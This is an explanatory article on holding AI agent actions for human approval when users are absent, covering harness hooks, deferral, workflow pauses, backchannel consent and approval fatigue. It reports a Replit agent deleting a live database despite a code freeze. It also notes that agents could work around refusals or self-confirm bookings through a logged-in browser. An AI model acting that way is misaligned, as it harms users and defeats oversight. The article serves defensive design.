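# Human approval for AI agent actions when the user is absent

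## When an agent needs permission and nobody is there

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to plan and carry out the steps needed to reach a goal set by a person. Those steps might include searching the web, editing files or paying for something. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, says there is no agreed definition, but most agents plan, decide and act with some independence.

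Many agents stop before certain actions and ask a person for permission. Often nobody is there to give it, because the agent works at night, on a timer, or in the background while its user does something else. Some systems then refuse the action, some wait, and some go ahead.

### How software stops an action

A language model only produces text. A separate program sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, carries out any action the reply specifies, and sends back the result. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program the harness. A tool call is the model's written request to use one of the harness's functions, such as a web search, a file edit, or a payment. A tool call has no effect until the harness runs it, so the harness can check it first.

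An approval request is a record of one proposed action that may not run until a person allows it. The person entitled to answer, called the approver, may be the agent's user or someone else, such as a manager. *Guardrails and human review*, in OpenAI's documentation for agent developers, gives the example of a customer-support agent with a tool that cancels orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model produces a call to cancel order 123, the software records an interruption instead of running the tool. The developer's application receives the interruption with a saved state of the whole run. Once someone approves or rejects the cancellation, the run resumes from that state.

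Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a comparable control. A developer's code can inspect a tool call before it runs and return one of four decisions: allow, deny, ask, or defer. "Defer" ends the agent's turn before the call runs, so the developer can resume the call later. In general, deferral means suspending an action until a decision is made or a deadline passes.

The permission check should sit outside the model, because the model can ignore instructions. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies, although its user had repeatedly declared a code freeze. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, points out that the freeze existed only as instructions to the model, that one credential opened both the test system and the live one, and that no human saw the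 exact command before it ran. The slides also warn people who write their own automation that a harness's permission prompts cover only its own tool calls. A program that publishes grades by contacting the university's course software directly will not trigger a prompt unless its author builds one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent should ask a person for approval if any of three conditions holds: the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. A cheap action that is almost certain to succeed therefore still needs approval if nobody can reverse it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them ask for approval during a run.

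### Watched and unwatched runs

Approval requests work only if someone answers them. A run is watched if a person is present to do so, and unwatched otherwise.

Scheduling has made it common for agents to run with nobody watching. Anthropic lets users save instructions that its servers carry out every night, whenever a monitoring system raises an alarm, or whenever a colleague proposes a change to a program, even if the user's laptop is closed. The user may have written the instructions weeks earlier, and Anthropic does not count them as approval for actions during the run. The trigger shows only that someone with access to the account stored the text in advance.

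A task scheduled for office hours may still run when nobody is watching. Anthropic offers tasks that run on the user's own computer, and if the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, the software runs the task when the computer wakes. Anthropic warns that a task set for 09:00 can therefore start at 23:00.

The user may also be absent during a long task that wasn't scheduled, because the agent may reach a sensitive step hours or days after the user gave the instruction. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper on how agents prove what they may do, describes requiring real-time permission at that point as impractical.

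A person can also start a job and then go to bed. Under Joshi's rule, work counts as watched only if it began with a message from the person, which keeps timers and other agents from using the person's authority. But the message cannot show whether that person is still at the screen, and Joshi lists a chat that keeps running after its user has left among the cases where the rule fails. It is better to check whether anyone is present at the time of the approval request than at the start of the run.

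### A ticket at 23:00

Suppose a user has asked an agent to find a ticket for a trip. At 23:00 the agent finds a non-refundable ticket for €450, which is €50 cheaper than booking later. The agent needs the user's permission to buy it, but the user will not look at a phone until 07:00.

Two things can go wrong. The agent may miss an opportunity by not buying when the user would gladly have said yes, and the user then loses the saving. It may also make an unwanted purchase. If the user would have said no, perhaps because the trip fell through that evening, they have paid €450 for nothing. Making the agent readier to buy reduces missed opportunities but increases unwanted purchases, unless the agent also learns more about what the user wants.

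In the forum post *Scheduled Tasks waiting on approvals... in the middle of the night!*, jld, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, complains of waking up to find that a scheduled task had spent the night waiting for permission to use its tools. One post can't establish how often this happens, but it does show why people who schedule work at night come to resent approval requests.

### Five responses

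The software around the agent can respond to the user's absence in five ways.

| Response | What happens to the ticket | Error that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent does not buy, and the request is closed | Missed opportunity |
| Wait | The request stays open until the user answers | Missed opportunity, if the fare has gone by 07:00 |
| Rely on standing permission | The agent buys if the ticket falls within limits set earlier | Unwanted purchase if plans have changed; missed opportunity if the limits are too tight |
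| Let a substitute decide | Another person or a program answers at 23:00 | Either, depending on the substitute's judgement |
| Act and seek approval afterwards | The agent buys, and the user reviews the purchase at 07:00 | Unwanted purchase |

When developers run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from a script with no permission mode set, current versions by default deny any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or some other means of approving it. Joshi wants every unwatched run to refuse immediately, because a request addressed to nobody "waits forever", and wants the refusal to include the reason, that nobody was there. Joshi argues that a bare "denied" invites the model to try again or look for a way around the refusal. This is more an argument than a measured result, and Joshi leaves open whether models do retry a refused action in another form. The clearer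 drawback of refusing is that someone has to redesign each automated task so that it can finish without asking.

If the agent waits, the decision stays with the user. A scheduled task on the user's own computer stalls at a permission prompt until the user opens the session and answers. Of the five harnesses whose behaviour Joshi noted, four wait indefinitely, though this is based on Joshi's notes and memory, not on records that others can check. The agent can do other work in the meantime. In the design described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system saves the proposed call, sends the request to the approver and gives the agent a reference number for the pending approval, which leaves the agent free to continue with other tasks. Our traveller's agent could spend the night comparing hotels. Waiting requires somewhere to store the request and a rule for what happens if no answer comes.

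Standing permission is permission given in advance for a class of actions within stated limits. In the ticket example, the user might have said in the afternoon that the agent could buy anything under €500. Anthropic advises users to run a new scheduled task once by hand and choose "always allow" at each prompt, so that later runs skip most of the prompts. The user can inspect and revoke these permissions afterwards.

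Some products grant standing permission specifically for when the user is absent. Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, has a setting that lets a tool make changes without confirmation in scheduled and background runs, though the same action still requires confirmation when a user is present. Microsoft goes further with its agent for diagnosing and repairing cloud services, which runs scheduled tasks autonomously by default and offers review as an option. A useful principle from the UT Austin slides is "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission." Turning on Glean's setting is consistent with this, because the administrator has given permission, however broadly. Microsoft's default is harder to describe as anyone's decision if nobody looked at it.

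A colleague can approve actions in the user's place, but increasingly another model does. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human reviewers. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session's permission prompts. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had no code of their own to lose. Even so, the gap is large enough to undermine the assumption that a human who is present always catches dangerous actions better than a model.

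The result applies poorly to the ticket. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but only the traveller knows whether they still want to go. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that a model judging another model's actions lacks context the user never wrote down. A substitute may also return the question to the user, as auto mode does after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In an overnight run on Anthropic's servers, that prompt waits until someone answers it.

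Agents already routinely act before getting approval when their work is easy to inspect and reverse. Claude Code has a mode that lets the agent edit files in the user's working folder without asking, and Anthropic recommends it to people who would rather review the changes afterwards. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, and at the lowest the agent needs no approval, though people may audit its actions later. The UT Austin slides describe a narrower option, a "break-glass" route for emergencies with stricter identity checks, fuller logging and a review afterwards. Buying a cheap, non-refundable ticket fits none of these approaches well, because it is hardly an emergency and is difficult to undo.

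### Late approval and retroactive approval

An agent that waits for permission and one that acts first can look the same to a user who was asleep. Either way, the user finds a message on their phone at 07:00 and may press a button marked "approve". Pressing it authorizes the action only if the agent waited, because otherwise the action has already happened.

Late approval is a user's answer that comes after a long wait but before the agent has taken the requested action. For example, an agent might hold a €450 purchase overnight until the user answers at 07:00, and make it only if the user says yes. OpenAI's software lets a developer store the state of an interrupted run and resume the same run whenever the decision arrives.

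Retroactive approval is a person's sign-off on an action that has already been carried out. For example, an agent buys a ticket at 23:00 and the user approves the purchase at 07:00. A user who refuses may complain, withdraw the agent's permissions or try to recover the money, but the seller has already been paid. An approval is retroactive if a refusal would come too late to stop the action.

A single review can cover both work an agent has already done and a step that hasn't happened yet. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro uses agents that work on research code overnight and return finished pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a shared program) for engineers to review by morning. The agents have already written the code and used the computing time, so the engineer approves that work retroactively. The engineer can still reject the merge because it has not happened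 yet.

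## How pending actions are held and resumed

If the traveller's agent is to wait from 23:00 until 07:00, the system must block the €450 purchase overnight and still be able to make it in the morning. This is harder than showing a prompt, because the software may restart overnight, two people may answer at once, and the agent may have other work that partly depends on the ticket.

### Why "ask first" is not a hold

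The easiest approach is to write "ask me before you buy anything" in the agent's instructions, but this leaves the purchase tool enabled while the user is away. If the model calls the tool anyway, the harness runs the call, with no record that a person was supposed to approve it first.

Although the model will often comply, Errico (2026) argues in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for controlling agents' actions before they run, that a model cannot serve as a security boundary. The same input can produce different outputs, and the model reads web pages, emails and tool results in which an attacker may have planted instructions. Even without an attacker, a control that relies on the model behaving well fails when the model is confused or wrong. The code freeze that the Replit agent ignored was a control of this kind.

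A hold puts the decision in code that the model cannot skip. AARM requires a compliant system to intercept each action before it runs and rules out any mode that bypasses the policy check. Its proposed test is to set up a condition that should suspend an action, submit such an action, and verify that nothing changed on the target system.

A hold, like a harness's permission prompts, stops an action only if the agent takes it through a tool that the hold covers. In Claude Code, a hook is developer-written code that runs at a set point, such as just before a tool call. Anthropic gives an example of a hook that stops the file-writing tools from changing a settings file, and warns that the hook won't run if the model changes the file with a shell command. Similarly, a hold on a "buy ticket" tool won't stop an agent from buying the ticket through a web browser with a saved credit card.

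### One request from start to finish

OpenClaw's *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a 2026 design document, describes in unusual detail how an approval request should be handled from creation to final outcome. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and control through chat apps, a web page or a phone. Its central program, the Gateway, connects these interfaces to the agent.

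The document describes a planned change to OpenClaw, so an actual installation may behave differently. When the document was written, OpenClaw kept approval requests only in memory, with separate managers for shell commands and plugins, and finished requests disappeared after 15 seconds. Two settings in the released software could also cause an unanswered request to be approved. The plan first adds a database and a shared approval service, then buttons, a web page and phone apps. It removes approval by timeout in the fifth and last stage.

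Suppose the traveller's agent calls an OpenClaw plugin at 23:00 to buy tickets, and the plugin requires approval. The Gateway checks the request and prepares a description that is safe to show to an approver. It then writes a row to its database with the status "pending" and sets up a waiter, a part of the running program that will pass the decision back to the agent. The Gateway sends notifications only after the waiter is set up, because otherwise an approver could answer before the program was ready to receive the decision.

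The row contains a unique identifier, the session that raised the request, the device that made it, the safe description, and the creation and expiry times. Later the Gateway adds the decision, why the request closed and who closed it. The Gateway keeps the executable call in memory, not in the row, because the call may include passwords or other secrets. It keeps a finished row for 30 days.

Only the Gateway keeps the record of a pending action. The agent can request approval, wait and act on the verdict, but it stores nothing itself. The phone app, the web page and the Telegram button all send their answers to the Gateway, and none of them keeps its own copy of the status. If a notification fails after someone has decided, the decision stands, and the app can look up the record later.

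Once there is a decision, the Gateway wakes the waiter, which returns the decision to the agent's blocked call. The exchange with the approver, including the approval prompt, takes place outside the conversation that the model reads.

A request can be in one of five states.

| State | How a request gets there | Does the action run? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The Gateway creates the record | Not yet |
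| Allowed | An approver allows the action once, or always | Yes |
| Denied | An approver refuses, a trusted component returns a garbled verdict, or no route to an approver exists | No |
| Expired | The deadline passes | No |
| Cancelled | Someone stops the run, or the Gateway shuts down or restarts | No |

A request can change state only while it is "pending", so an approver can't revive an expired request and the agent has to make a new one. For the agent, "denied", "expired" and "cancelled" all have the effect of a refusal. The record lists them separately so that someone checking in the morning can tell whether a person denied the request or an overnight restart ended it.

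"Allowed" means only that someone approved the purchase, not that the agent attempted it or that it worked. If the Gateway crashes just after recording the approval, the row will still read "allowed", although the call it authorized has been lost from memory. For one-time approvals, the design includes a separate field that records when the agent used the approval, so an allowed row with that field empty indicates an approval that never took effect.

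### Making the first answer final

Suppose the traveller taps "allow" on a phone while a partner, who is also entitled to answer, clicks "deny" on the web page. If the program checks that the status is "pending" and then writes the new status as a separate step, two copies of it could both read "pending" before either writes. The slower copy would then overwrite the faster one's decision, perhaps after the agent had already bought the ticket.

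OpenClaw checks and updates a request in a single database command, which sets the request to "allowed" only if it is still pending and has not expired. The database runs these commands one at a time, so the second to arrive matches no row and changes nothing. Programmers call this compare-and-set. OpenClaw's older in-memory version also kept the first answer, but only among answers that reached the same process.

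If an answer changed nothing, the Gateway then reads the row to determine what to tell the person who sent it. If the answer matches the recorded one, the Gateway reports success. This helps when a phone loses its signal just after the tap and sends the answer again. If the answers conflict, the Gateway returns the recorded decision, and the page shows that someone has resolved the request elsewhere. Someone without permission to see the request gets the same "not found" response as for a request that never existed.

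The same command enforces the deadline, using the Gateway's clock rather than the phone's. An answer that arrives at the exact moment of expiry is too late. The Gateway also sets timers, but only to prompt itself to act on time. It compares the stored expiry time with its clock whenever someone reads or answers the request, so a lost timer can't leave a request open.

Under OpenClaw's rule, a "deny" that arrives one second after an "allow" doesn't stop the purchase, even if the agent hasn't yet made it. A partner who objects too late must try to stop the agent itself. A system could instead let a refusal win until the action begins. That would be more cautious, but "allowed" would no longer be final, and the software would have to check again for objections just before acting.

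### Keeping a process waiting

The simplest way to pause is to leave the program running while it waits. When Anthropic's agent software calls a developer's hook, the agent by default does nothing more until the hook returns. The hook can message a person and wait for the reply. The default time limit for most kinds of hook is 600 seconds, and if a hook that guards a tool call takes longer, the software blocks the call.

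The traveller's eight-hour night is 48 times that limit. A developer can raise the limit, but the process must then keep running until morning, with its memory intact and the computer awake. Small faults in the code that handles the wait can also cause failures. In earlier versions of Claude Code, if the user interrupted the agent before a hook had returned its decision, the tool call could still go ahead. Early versions also reported a hook's timeout to the model as a rejection by the user, which made unattended sessions stop and wait for input. Anthropic has since fixed both faults.

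OpenClaw's design adds a database record, but the action still depends on a waiting process. Some systems that appear to store more also depend on one. OpenClaw's designers found that Omnigent, another agent system, kept its active requests in the memory of one process and did not use its database table for pending calls, which Omnigent's developers later removed.

### Saving a workflow

A workflow platform runs a program as a series of steps and saves its progress, so the program can stop completely and continue later, possibly on another machine. Temporal is one such platform. In its example *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a user asks an agent to delete all test data from a production database. A language model proposes an action, and the workflow pauses if the action is risky.

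The approver's decision arrives as a Signal, Temporal's name for a message to a workflow that has already started. The Signal includes a request identifier, and the workflow accepts the decision only if the identifier matches the pending request, so an approval meant for an earlier request can't authorize a later deletion. According to Temporal, the workflow can wait for hours, days or indefinitely without using any computing power, and its deadline survives a crash. The example is a demonstration that prints a message instead of deleting anything.

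Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a similar facility, in which a workflow validates an expense claim, waits up to seven days for approval, and then processes it. Cloudflare suggests this approach for waits of months or years, since no agent has to keep running.

Cloudflare has another method for agents that write small programs to call several tools. When such a program reaches a call that needs approval, the software records the call and its arguments and abandons the program. After approval, it runs the program again from the beginning. For each call that had already finished, the software supplies the result from its log instead of making the call again. When the program reaches the approved call, the software carries it out and the program continues. This avoids having to save a half-finished program, but it only works if the program takes the same path both times. For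 example, a program that chooses its next step by the time of day may not reach the same call when it runs again.

A system that saves the workflow still needs somewhere to keep the list of pending requests. In Cloudflare's sample code, the workflow waits for approval while the agent keeps a separate list of pending approvals to show on screen. When someone approves a request, the code releases the workflow and then deletes the entry from the list, so a crash between the two steps would leave an approved request on the screen. The audit trail sample writes "approved" to the log before it releases the workflow, so a crash between those steps would leave the workflow waiting even though the log recorded an approval. A developer could fix both of these teaching examples, but they show what OpenClaw gains by having every screen refer to a single row.

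### Ending the session and resuming it

Claude Code's "defer" decision avoids waiting. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes it as intended for applications that start Claude Code as a separate program and read its output. After the developer's hook returns "defer" and the turn ends, the output contains the tool call's identifier, the tool's name and the exact input, and the call stays in the session's saved transcript.

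The application must then ask a person for a decision. Claude Code sets no time limit on the pause, but by default it deletes saved sessions after 30 days. When the answer arrives, the application reopens the session by its identifier, and the same tool call triggers the same hook again. The hook can now return "allow" to run the tool, "deny" to block it, or "defer" again if the application reopened the session before the person answered.

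Claude Code saves the proposed call but not the approval request. The developer has to store who was asked, what they answered and when, and the hook has to look up that answer when it runs again. With OpenAI's software, the application likewise has to keep the saved run.

Anthropic's version has some awkward limits:

- It works only when Claude Code runs without an interactive screen, and only if the model makes a single tool call in that turn. If the model makes several at once, Claude Code ignores "defer" and applies its ordinary permission rules. A call that those rules permit would then run without the pause the developer intended.
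- If the application reopens the session with a new message before the approver has answered, the model replies to the message and the deferred call does not run. An impatient "any news?" can therefore cost the traveller the ticket.
- Claude Code does not usually restore the session's earlier permission mode, so the application has to set it again.

When several hooks check the same call, "deny" overrides "defer", which overrides both "ask" and "allow". A hook that approves purchases under €500 therefore can't cancel another hook's pause.

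### What a restart does

An overnight update or a crash can stop the agent's process while an action is waiting for approval. What happens to the action then depends on what the system has saved outside that process.

| Method | What survives | What happens to the action |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting process with no saved record | Nothing | It does not run, and the agent has to propose it again |
| OpenClaw's design | The record, now marked "cancelled" | It does not run, and the agent has to propose it again |
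| Temporal or Cloudflare workflow | The workflow and its wait | It can run once someone approves |
| Claude Code's "defer" | The session on disk | It can run when the application resumes the session |

OpenClaw deliberately cancels pending actions when its Gateway restarts but keeps the record of them. The Gateway generates a new run number each time it starts, then marks any pending requests with an older number as cancelled because of a restart. An approver who opens an old link can see what happened but can no longer approve the action.

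The designers give two reasons for not saving the call itself. It can contain sensitive details that they don't want in a database, and they didn't build it as a job that another process could resume. A shell command may depend on the folder it started in, on temporary files, or on a login that existed only in the old process. If the Gateway restored the command without these, the approver could authorize something that behaves differently from what they saw.

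For the traveller, though, a three-minute update at 03:00 would destroy a request that had four hours left to wait. The agent could ask again only if something restarted it, and the traveller would then face a second request for the same ticket. OpenClaw's approach is reasonable for shell commands that someone will probably approve within minutes. A saved workflow is better for purchases that regularly wait overnight, provided the software rechecks the facts before it acts.

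When a saved Claude Code session resumes, the tool needed for the pending call may be missing, for example because the outside service that provides it is not connected. Current versions report this, keep the call pending, and do not pass new messages to the model until the developer restores the tool or explicitly drops the call. Before version 2.1.319, Claude Code answered the new message and dropped the call.

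A crash is worst after approval, when the airline has charged the card but the agent's software has not yet saved the result. After the restart, the software's records don't show whether the purchase happened, and repeating it may buy a second ticket. One remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a call. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools for agents, which requires a key for every tool that changes data. If the same key arrives again within 24 hours, the system returns the first result instead of repeating the action. This works only if whoever performs the action stores the key. A crash can stop the agent's own software from saving a record, so for a ticket the airline would have to recognise the repeat.

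### Letting the agent carry on

An agent that stops at its first pending request may sit idle all night. To keep working, it needs an immediate reply to its tool call, even though the action has not run yet. Pan and Hou's system replies with a reference number for the pending approval and an estimate of the wait. The system also saves the call, including the tool's name, the parameters, the records they refer to and the risk assessment. When the approver decides, the system sends the agent an event with the outcome and, if the request was denied, the approver's reasons.

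In that system, 20 of the 85 tools require approval, so an agent would stall often if each request blocked it. Pan and Hou argue that letting the agent continue while a request is pending prevents one risky operation from blocking the whole session. This seems right, but they don't report how much time it saves. Their experiment on 50 tasks compared their entire interface with a conventional one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of continuing.

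Carrying on also creates a risk that the model will treat "pending" as success or failure. It may tell a colleague that the traveller is coming as if the ticket had been bought, or look for another seller and ask for a second ticket as if the purchase had failed.

AARM separates pausing an action until a human approves it from suspending one because the system lacks the context to judge it. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, likewise lists escalation to a human separately from deferral until some condition holds. Errico gives rules for which of the agent's other actions may proceed in the meantime, but only for suspensions caused by missing context. The rules carry over to human approval, because a step that depends on the delayed action lacks its result whatever the reason for the delay.

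AARM requires any action that depends on the output of a suspended action to wait too, without exception. Independent actions should proceed unless the developer documents a reason to hold them. The system also has to track the order in which suspended actions are meant to run.

Suppose the agent proposes three actions at 23:00:

1. Buy the €450 ticket.
2. Reserve an aisle seat, using the booking reference from the purchase.
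3. Compare hotels near the destination.

The agent can't buy the ticket until the traveller approves, and it can't reserve a seat until the purchase produces a booking reference. The hotel comparison doesn't depend on the purchase, so the agent can finish it by midnight. If the traveller approves at 07:00, the system buys the ticket and then moves on to the seat reservation, which may need separate approval if the seat costs extra. If the traveller refuses, the seat reservation can never go ahead, so the system should close both the purchase and the reservation.

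If the third action were booking a non-refundable room instead of comparing hotels, it would still need no output from the ticket purchase, so under Errico's definition it would remain independent and should proceed. But the booking makes sense only if the traveller goes. Unless the hotel tool has its own approval rule, the traveller could refuse the flight at 07:00 and find that the agent has already paid for a room. The definition covers only dependence on data, so a developer who adopts it should also hold actions that share a purpose with the pending one if they would be costly to reverse.

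Even dependence on data can be hard to detect. A missing booking reference is obvious, because the reservation tool can't run without it. The dependence is harder to see when a model summarises a result and uses the summary several steps later. Errico treats tracking information through such changes as an unsolved problem. The system could ask the model which actions depend on which, but that would return some control to the component that Errico says not to trust with it.

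Suspended actions can also pile up. An agent that works all night may produce dozens of steps that all depend on a guess about one unanswered question. AARM therefore requires a limit on the number of suspended actions in a session. If the limit is two, the ticket and the seat fill it, and the system refuses the next action that would have to wait. Errico leaves the number to whoever deploys the system and gives no data to guide the choice. The rule may also be stricter than necessary. Once a session exceeds its limit, the system must deny "subsequent actions", which could be read to include a harmless hotel search. A sensible implementation would refuse only new actions that have to wait and let the agent finish work that doesn't need an answer.

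## Reaching the approver and reviewing the backlog

The traveller can save €50 only if someone entitled to answer the approval request hears about it in time. A prompt on the laptop where the agent runs reaches only someone at that laptop. A phone message also reaches someone who is out at dinner, but not someone who has silenced the phone and gone to sleep.

### Asking on another device

Banks and call centres needed a way to get a customer's consent through the customer's own phone before AI agents did. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, defined one for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes login standards. The protocol's short name is CIBA. When an agent uses it, it has four steps:

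1. The agent's software sends a request directly to the provider, the service that manages the user's login. The request identifies the user, for example by email address, and states what access the agent wants.
2. The provider replies at once with an identifier for the request and the number of seconds before it lapses.
3. The provider contacts the user's phone. The user logs in there and allows or refuses the request.
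4. If the user allows it, the agent's software collects an access token, a string of characters that a service such as a payment system accepts as proof of permission.

The identifier, which the specification calls auth_req_id, links the answer to the request. It contains at least 128 bits of randomness, so nobody can realistically guess it. The provider accepts it only from the program that made the request, so someone who copies it from a log would also need that program's credentials to collect the token. The identifier stops working once the program has collected the token.

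The request can also carry a short "binding message". The specification's example is W4SCT, a code meant to appear on both the phone and the screen where the transaction began, so the user can check that they match. That works at a shop till, but at 23:00 nobody is looking at the agent's screen, and the code doesn't show the traveller that a tap will spend €450. Auth0, which sells login software, supports an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets the agent send a structured description of the transaction so that the phone can show a payee and an amount. Auth0 makes this optional, but an overnight request for money makes little sense without it.

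The agent's software can poll the provider, which means repeatedly checking whether the user has answered. The default minimum gap between checks is five seconds, so polling at that rate from 23:00 to 07:00 takes 5,760 checks. A provider can hold each check open for up to 30 seconds, which can cut the total to about 960.

CIBA also lets the provider notify the software. In "ping" mode, the provider sends the identifier to a web address that the developer registered, and the software then collects the token. In "push" mode, the provider sends the token itself to that address. Ping suits an overnight wait best, because one message replaces hundreds or thousands of checks and the software still has to prove its identity before it gets the token. But ping mode needs an address that the provider can reach, which a program on a home laptop usually lacks. The software must also track the deadline,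 since the provider need not send a ping when a request expires.

Some details suggest that CIBA's designers expected the user to be nearby. The sample request expires after 120 seconds, and although the agent's software can ask for longer, the provider doesn't have to agree. Providers can also require every request to include a user's secret code, to guard against unwanted requests from strangers who know the user's phone number. The software must not store the code, so it has to ask the user for it each time, which it can't do while the user is away. A provider that uses these codes would have to exempt unattended agents, as the specification suggests doing for programs that already have a secure session with the user.

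### Letting the airline describe the purchase

In CIBA, the program that needs permission determines when to request it and supplies the description. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes giving both jobs to the service that would carry out the action.

In the July 2025 version, an agent that tries to book a flight contacts the airline as usual. The airline's system recognises the caller as an agent and applies a rule, such as requiring confirmation for any flight over $100. If confirmation is needed, the system replies with three web addresses: one for a confirmation server, one for the pending transaction, and one where the agent can later collect the result. The user logs in to the confirmation server, which fetches a description from the airline with the flight number, date and price. The airline has signed this description cryptographically, so nobody can alter it unnoticed.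 If the user accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the description back, and the airline completes the booking.

The main benefit is that the model writes none of what the user reads. If the agent misread the conversation and chose business class for a traveller who wanted economy, its own description of the flight might also be wrong, but the airline's would show the real price. The airline also keeps signed evidence that the user agreed. A bank could also collect account numbers on the confirmation page, so the model never sees them.

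CHEQ does less for an absent user. The agent's app passes the addresses to the user's browser, and the draft doesn't explain how to alert someone who has closed it. The confirmation server checks who has logged in, but not whether a human is clicking, so an agent that controls a browser where the user is already logged in could confirm its own booking. The July text also left the signature format undecided. Rosenberg and colleagues last revised the draft in October 2025, and it expired in April 2026 without adoption by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards. An airline could still use the idea, but an agent developer can't expect services to support it.

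### Deputies and who may answer

If the approver is asleep, the system can escalate the request, which means sending it to another person who may answer it. For example, if the €450 fare ends at midnight and the traveller hasn't replied by 23:20, the system could ask the traveller's partner, who would have 40 minutes to decide.

The partner's authority has to come from the traveller, who should decide beforehand who the deputy is, what the deputy may approve and up to what amount. The traveller's failure to reply at 23:20 doesn't give the partner that authority. The agent shouldn't choose the deputy either, because an agent trying to finish its task could keep asking people until one says yes. In a company, the list of deputies fits naturally in the rules attached to each tool. The *Agent-First Tool API* design works this way, sending each request to the approvers named in the tool's permission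 policy.

A deputy needs to know the relevant facts as well as have the authority to approve. A traveler's partner may know that a trip is off. An engineer on night duty can decide whether to restart a server but probably doesn't know whether a colleague still wants to fly to Lisbon. If no deputy has both the authority and the knowledge, the request should stay with the original approver. If it goes to a deputy, it keeps its deadline, and the deputy and the original approver should see the same record.

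Someone who can open an approval request isn't necessarily entitled to answer it. People forward emails and share chat channels, and some email security software opens links automatically to check them. If opening a link were enough to approve a ticket purchase, anyone who received the link could approve it, as could the security software, or the agent if it can read the traveller's inbox. The link should therefore only open the request, and the server should check who is answering and whether that person is still an authorised approver.

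Auth0's emails follow this pattern, since the link opens a page where the user has to log in. Auth0 still prefers to notify users through its own phone app, because an attacker can imitate an email and lead the user to a fake login page. The same check has to cover every way of answering, including typed chat commands. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, fixed in March 2026, that had let some people who weren't on the approver list approve pending commands.

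### Ninety-six requests at 07:00

A single ticket is an easy case, but an agent that works all night on a larger job may leave many requests. Wang and colleagues note that one coding task, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can produce dozens of approval prompts.

Suppose an agent makes 12 requests an hour for eight hours and can carry on with other work while the requests wait. At 07:00 the approver finds 96 requests, which take 72 minutes to review at 45 seconds each. If the agent keeps making requests at the same rate during the review, the approver needs about 85 minutes to catch up.

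If each request lapses after an hour, only the 12 from the last hour remain, and reviewing them takes nine minutes. But the system has refused the other 84 without anyone seeing them. It refused them because of when they arrived, so a harmless request from 02:00 and a dangerous one from 02:05 were both refused. The approver will probably want to know what the agent failed to do, and just reading through the 84 lapsed requests at five seconds each takes another seven minutes.

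The figure of 45 seconds is an assumption, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports measured review times. In its experiment, 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 actions proposed by an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. One group of 20, which saw only a short description of each action, took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. Another group, which saw the exact action, the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done, took a median of 38.6 seconds and approved 32.5%.

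At the faster pace, the 96 requests would take about 26 minutes instead of 72, but the approver would see less. In the experiment, people who saw less approved more of the actions they should have refused. Even the participants with a full log, who had only 12 decisions to make, approved almost a third of those actions.

### Whether attention lasts

A long backlog may cause approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, a figure Anthropic put at 97% in August 2026.

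A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they do read some things. But a user can reject a plan because a different approach would be better, and a routine command rarely offers that choice, so the gap between rejecting 3% of commands and 39% of plans is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks.

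Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is more informative, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the late group may have included more people who click quickly, which could explain part of the decline.

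If the drop is real, it matters a good deal for a backlog of 96, because 46 of the requests come after the fiftieth.

In surveys and interviews, people also report approving agent actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. The sample wasn't representative, but the results suggest that reviewing code carefully and knowing the risks don't ensure careful approval. Participants in the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. Repeated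 approval may therefore reflect habit or tiredness more than growing trust.

Anthropic has also studied millions of interactions to learn how people supervise agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users rely on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent you are watching, but it doesn't work when nobody is there to interrupt.

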